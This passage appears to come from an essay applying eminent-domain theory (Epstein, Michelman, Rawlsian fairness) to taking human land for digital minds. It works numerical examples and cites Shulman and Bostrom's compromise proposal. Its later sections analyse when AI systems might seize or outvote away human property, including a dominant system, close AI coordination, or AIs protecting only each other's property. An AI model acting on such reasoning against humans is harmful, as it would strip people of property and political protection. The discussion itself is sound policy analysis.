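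Foster (1987), an economist who reviewed the book, reports that Epstein also wants people to share the gains in proportion to the wealth they already have. This would discourage groups from using politics to enrich themselves at others' expense. The 1,000 farms produce a surplus of $1,480 million if the project pays every family's reserve price. If humans hold 90% of all wealth and digital minds 10%, the rule would give humans $1,332 million of the surplus and the minds $148 million. If the minds own nothing, they would get nothing, even though their need might be the reason for the taking. The rule is also hard to apply if the surplus consists of good lives for the minds, because nobody can transfer part of a good life to someone else.

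Epstein regards most welfare programmes as uncompensated takings from the people who pay for them, so a programme to help poor digital minds would presumably count as one too. He does allow some takings for private projects that depend on particular land, such as mines and dams, if the owner receives a bonus above market value plus legal costs. A computing site might qualify if it could not be built anywhere else.

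Foster objects that charity can benefit the people who pay for it. If 10,000 people each pledge $100 on condition that all the others do the same, each of them secures $1 million for a cause they care about. A tax can work the same way, since it stops people from leaving the cost to others. Some taxpayers will not care about the cause, but Epstein would let the government tax people for wars they oppose, and Foster sees no reason to treat charity differently. This is a good objection, and it could justify taxing people who want digital minds to live well. But it doesn't justify making the farm families contribute more than other taxpayers, so the state would still have to pay them in full.

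### The cost of leaving losers unpaid

Michelman (1967), in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, asks when the government should compensate people whom its projects harm. A utilitarian version of the answer compares three quantities:

- **Efficiency gains** are what the winners would pay for a project, minus what the losers would demand to accept it.
- **Settlement costs** are the time and effort needed to settle the losers' claims and similar claims by others. They don't include the compensation itself.
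- **Demoralisation costs** are the harms that come from leaving people unpaid. They include the distress of the losers and their sympathisers, and the output a society loses if people work and invest less because they fear similar treatment.

The government should drop a project if both settlement and demoralisation costs exceed the efficiency gains. Otherwise, it should choose the cheaper of the two. Here are three possible cases for the 1,000 farms, in millions of dollars:

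| Efficiency gains | Settlement costs | Demoralisation costs | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,480 | 50 | 200 | Take the farms and pay |
| 1,480 | 50 | 20 | Take the farms without paying |
| 40 | 50 | 200 | Leave the farms alone |

If a wealthy super-beneficiary wants the land, the efficiency gains will be so large that the third case rarely arises. Whether to pay then depends on how much harm demoralisation would do, and part of that harm is lost output. If AI systems did nearly all the work, discouraging humans would reduce output very little. The economic case for paying them would therefore weaken when they depended most on their property.

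Their distress would still count and might be severe. Michelman suggests that people can tolerate random losses, partly because they can insure against them, but remain anxious if a majority can deliberately impose losses on them. Humans who expected to lose whenever their interests were weighed against a super-beneficiary's would be in that position.

Michelman also offers a test of fairness, based on John Rawls's idea that people should judge institutions by principles they would accept without knowing their own place in society. Refusing to pay an owner is fair if the owner ought to be able to see that consistently refusing in such cases exposes people like them to less risk in the long run than consistently paying would. For instance, a new road may take customers away from a shop, but the shopkeeper benefits from living in a society that can build roads cheaply. This reasoning assumes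 that burdens even out over time, so it fails if land always passes from humans to digital minds.

The fairness and utilitarian approaches can give different answers. In one of Michelman's examples, conservation officials ban travel across a wilderness, and the owner of a small hunting camp has to close it. Fairness requires payment, but a utilitarian official might refuse if few people would ever hear about the case. Officials might refuse to pay a small human minority for the same reason.

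In Michelman's view, compensation guards against the suggestion that someone has suffered only because officials ranked another person's claim as "intrinsically superior to his own." The argument for super-patients does rank their claims as intrinsically superior. The argument for super-beneficiaries counts everyone's well-being equally, but a family that kept losing to digital minds might not notice the difference. Payment by the project would help here because, unlike payment by taxpayers, it would show that the project valued the land more than the family did.

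### Why a utilitarian might object to the payment

A simple utilitarian has no basic objection to taking the farm. Shulman and Bostrom describe, but do not recommend, the extreme conclusion that if everyone complied perfectly, humans should transfer everything to super-beneficiaries and die out once no longer useful.

On this view, the payment is harder to justify than the taking. If the project pays the family $520,000, it has that much less to spend on digital minds, who would get far more well-being from the money. The utilitarian would therefore pay only to achieve something else, such as preventing unrest or making officials check that the minds benefit. These could be strong reasons in practice, but without them the family would have no claim to the money.

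### What makes ordinary takings easier to accept

People who disagree about these theories may still accept condemning land for a road. The owner belongs to the public that will use the road, the state seldom needs the same family's land twice, and the owner can vote against the officials and take them to court. Each of these conditions could weaken if the recipients were digital minds.

If all the benefits went to the minds, the owners of the 1,000 farms would receive none. Shulman and Bostrom note that AI systems that work as advisers or assistants might have closer social ties to people than distant human strangers do, which is a reason to count them as part of the public. But including them wouldn't by itself ensure a fair exchange. If humans made up 1% of the combined population and everyone shared the benefits equally, humans would receive 1% of the benefits while giving up most of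 the land.

Takings might also become frequent. Digital minds could multiply until their wages barely covered the cost of running them, and according to Shulman and Bostrom, their claims to aid would then be practically insatiable. Land that met every mind's needs this year would not be enough next year. If a family's farm has a 0.1% chance of condemnation each year, the chance over fifty years is about 5%. If the annual chance is 5%, the fifty-year chance is about 92%. Even if the state paid in full each time and the family bought another farm with the money, they could never count on staying there.

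Limits on reproduction could keep such claims rare. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably restrict the practice. They might issue a fixed number of permits or require parents to deposit enough money to support each child. If such rules would be acceptable for humans with this ability, they may be acceptable for digital minds too.

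Unlike humans, AI systems cannot vote or sue today. But if digital minds gained equal votes and became a large majority, they could control taxes, public spending and property law. The courts would offer limited protection, because a large enough majority can amend a constitution. One solution is to make a mind and all its copies share a single vote. This would stop anyone from winning elections by copying themselves, but digital minds that were separate individuals could still outvote humans. Denying those minds the vote would protect human owners better, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that it might resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

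### Would AI systems respect human property?

A minority that can be outvoted may still be safe if the majority has its own reasons to leave property alone. Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AI systems would have such reasons if they owned property themselves. If they seized everything humans owned, each system would worry that its own property might be seized next. Even a system that kept its property would suffer, because others would stop working and investing.

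Alaska has about $1 trillion of wealth, not counting federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it all, and would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. Assadi also cites the economic collapse in Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the government nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops. That example is less clear, because Russia was also fighting a civil war.

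On this account, humans would not have to be useful to keep their property. Even if they lived entirely off their investments, taking those investments would alarm other owners. This goes further than Salib and Goldstein's model, in which peace depends on humans and AI systems trading with each other.

Assadi describes three situations in which the argument would fail:

- **One system overtakes everyone else.** No other powerful owners would be left to draw lessons from the seizure. Assadi puts the chance of runaway improvement through software alone, which could produce such a system, at 5–10%.
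- **AI systems become extremely good at coordinating.** They could then agree to take human property without fearing each other. Assadi doubts that coordination problems would disappear completely, because the systems could still hide information or break promises.
- **AI systems agree to protect only each other's property.** Assadi thinks this is more likely if the law denies them rights, which would give them a common cause, or if a powerful society of AI systems meets human society suddenly instead of growing up within it.

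The third situation seems the most serious, because a rule that protects only AI systems would be simple to state and easy to follow. Some American laws already single out AI systems, though to deny them personhood.

Assadi is writing about violent seizure, but paid takings should do much less damage to the security of property. Suppose an owner like the farm family faces a 5% chance of losing the farm each year. If the taker pays nothing, the expected loss is 5% of $520,000, or $26,000 a year. If it pays market value, the expected loss is 5% of $120,000, or $6,000 a year. If it pays the full reserve price, the expected loss is zero. Only the first loss is likely to make many owners stop investing.

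But this also means that Assadi's argument protects humans less well against paid takings. AI systems would have less to fear from the precedent, especially if they held property purely as an investment, because market value would then compensate them almost fully. It would undercompensate a family that loved its farm. AI systems might therefore support a rule that formally applied to everyone equally but harmed humans much more.

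A majority of digital minds might also lower the price later. According to Assadi, after the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokee and other tribes in the nineteenth century, the remaining tribes found it harder to take American offers seriously. Compensation likewise makes property secure only if owners trust that future payments will be as good as past ones. AIs that own property would have much more reason to defend the price if the same rule set the payment for their own property than if a special rule applied only to humans.

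### A small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise between human interests and the claims of super-beneficiaries. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants to maximise total well-being, the third option is about 99.99% as good as the second. They suggest that for humans it may be at least 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer.

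That last estimate depends on growth. Suppose the world has $500 trillion of wealth and 8 billion people. A 0.01% share would be worth about $6 per person. If total wealth grew a millionfold, the same share would be worth about $6 million per person. The division would therefore be a disaster for humans today, and is a proposal for a far richer future.

Shulman and Bostrom defend preserving human property rights as a wise compromise that allows for uncertainty about ethics and reduces the risk of conflict. They do not claim that these rights are part of the best moral theory. They compare the compromise to the common view that a society may protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as elderly or disabled people. Their argument works best before either side has won, when both can give up a small chance of getting everything for a good chance of getting nearly everything they want.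 A simple utilitarian who already controlled all the resources would have less reason to keep the bargain.

One way to make the bargain last would be to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong to design minds with that preference, since many people would object to engineering children to be loyal. They note that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences anyway, and might be able to add this one without causing inner conflict. These points reduce the worry, but if the minds respect human property only because humans designed them to, their agreement is still weak evidence that the arrangement is fair to them.

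The compromise does not require taking anything from anyone. If humans kept their $500 trillion while digital minds created new wealth until the total was 10,000 times larger, the human share would fall to 0.01%. Forced sales would be an issue mainly for things that are hard to make more of, such as land with a good power supply.

Eminent domain works one owner at a time, so humans could lose nearly all their land through a series of lawful, compensated takings. The compromise sets a minimum for humans as a group but does not say how to divide it among them. A few rich people could hold the entire 0.01% while the farm family had nothing.
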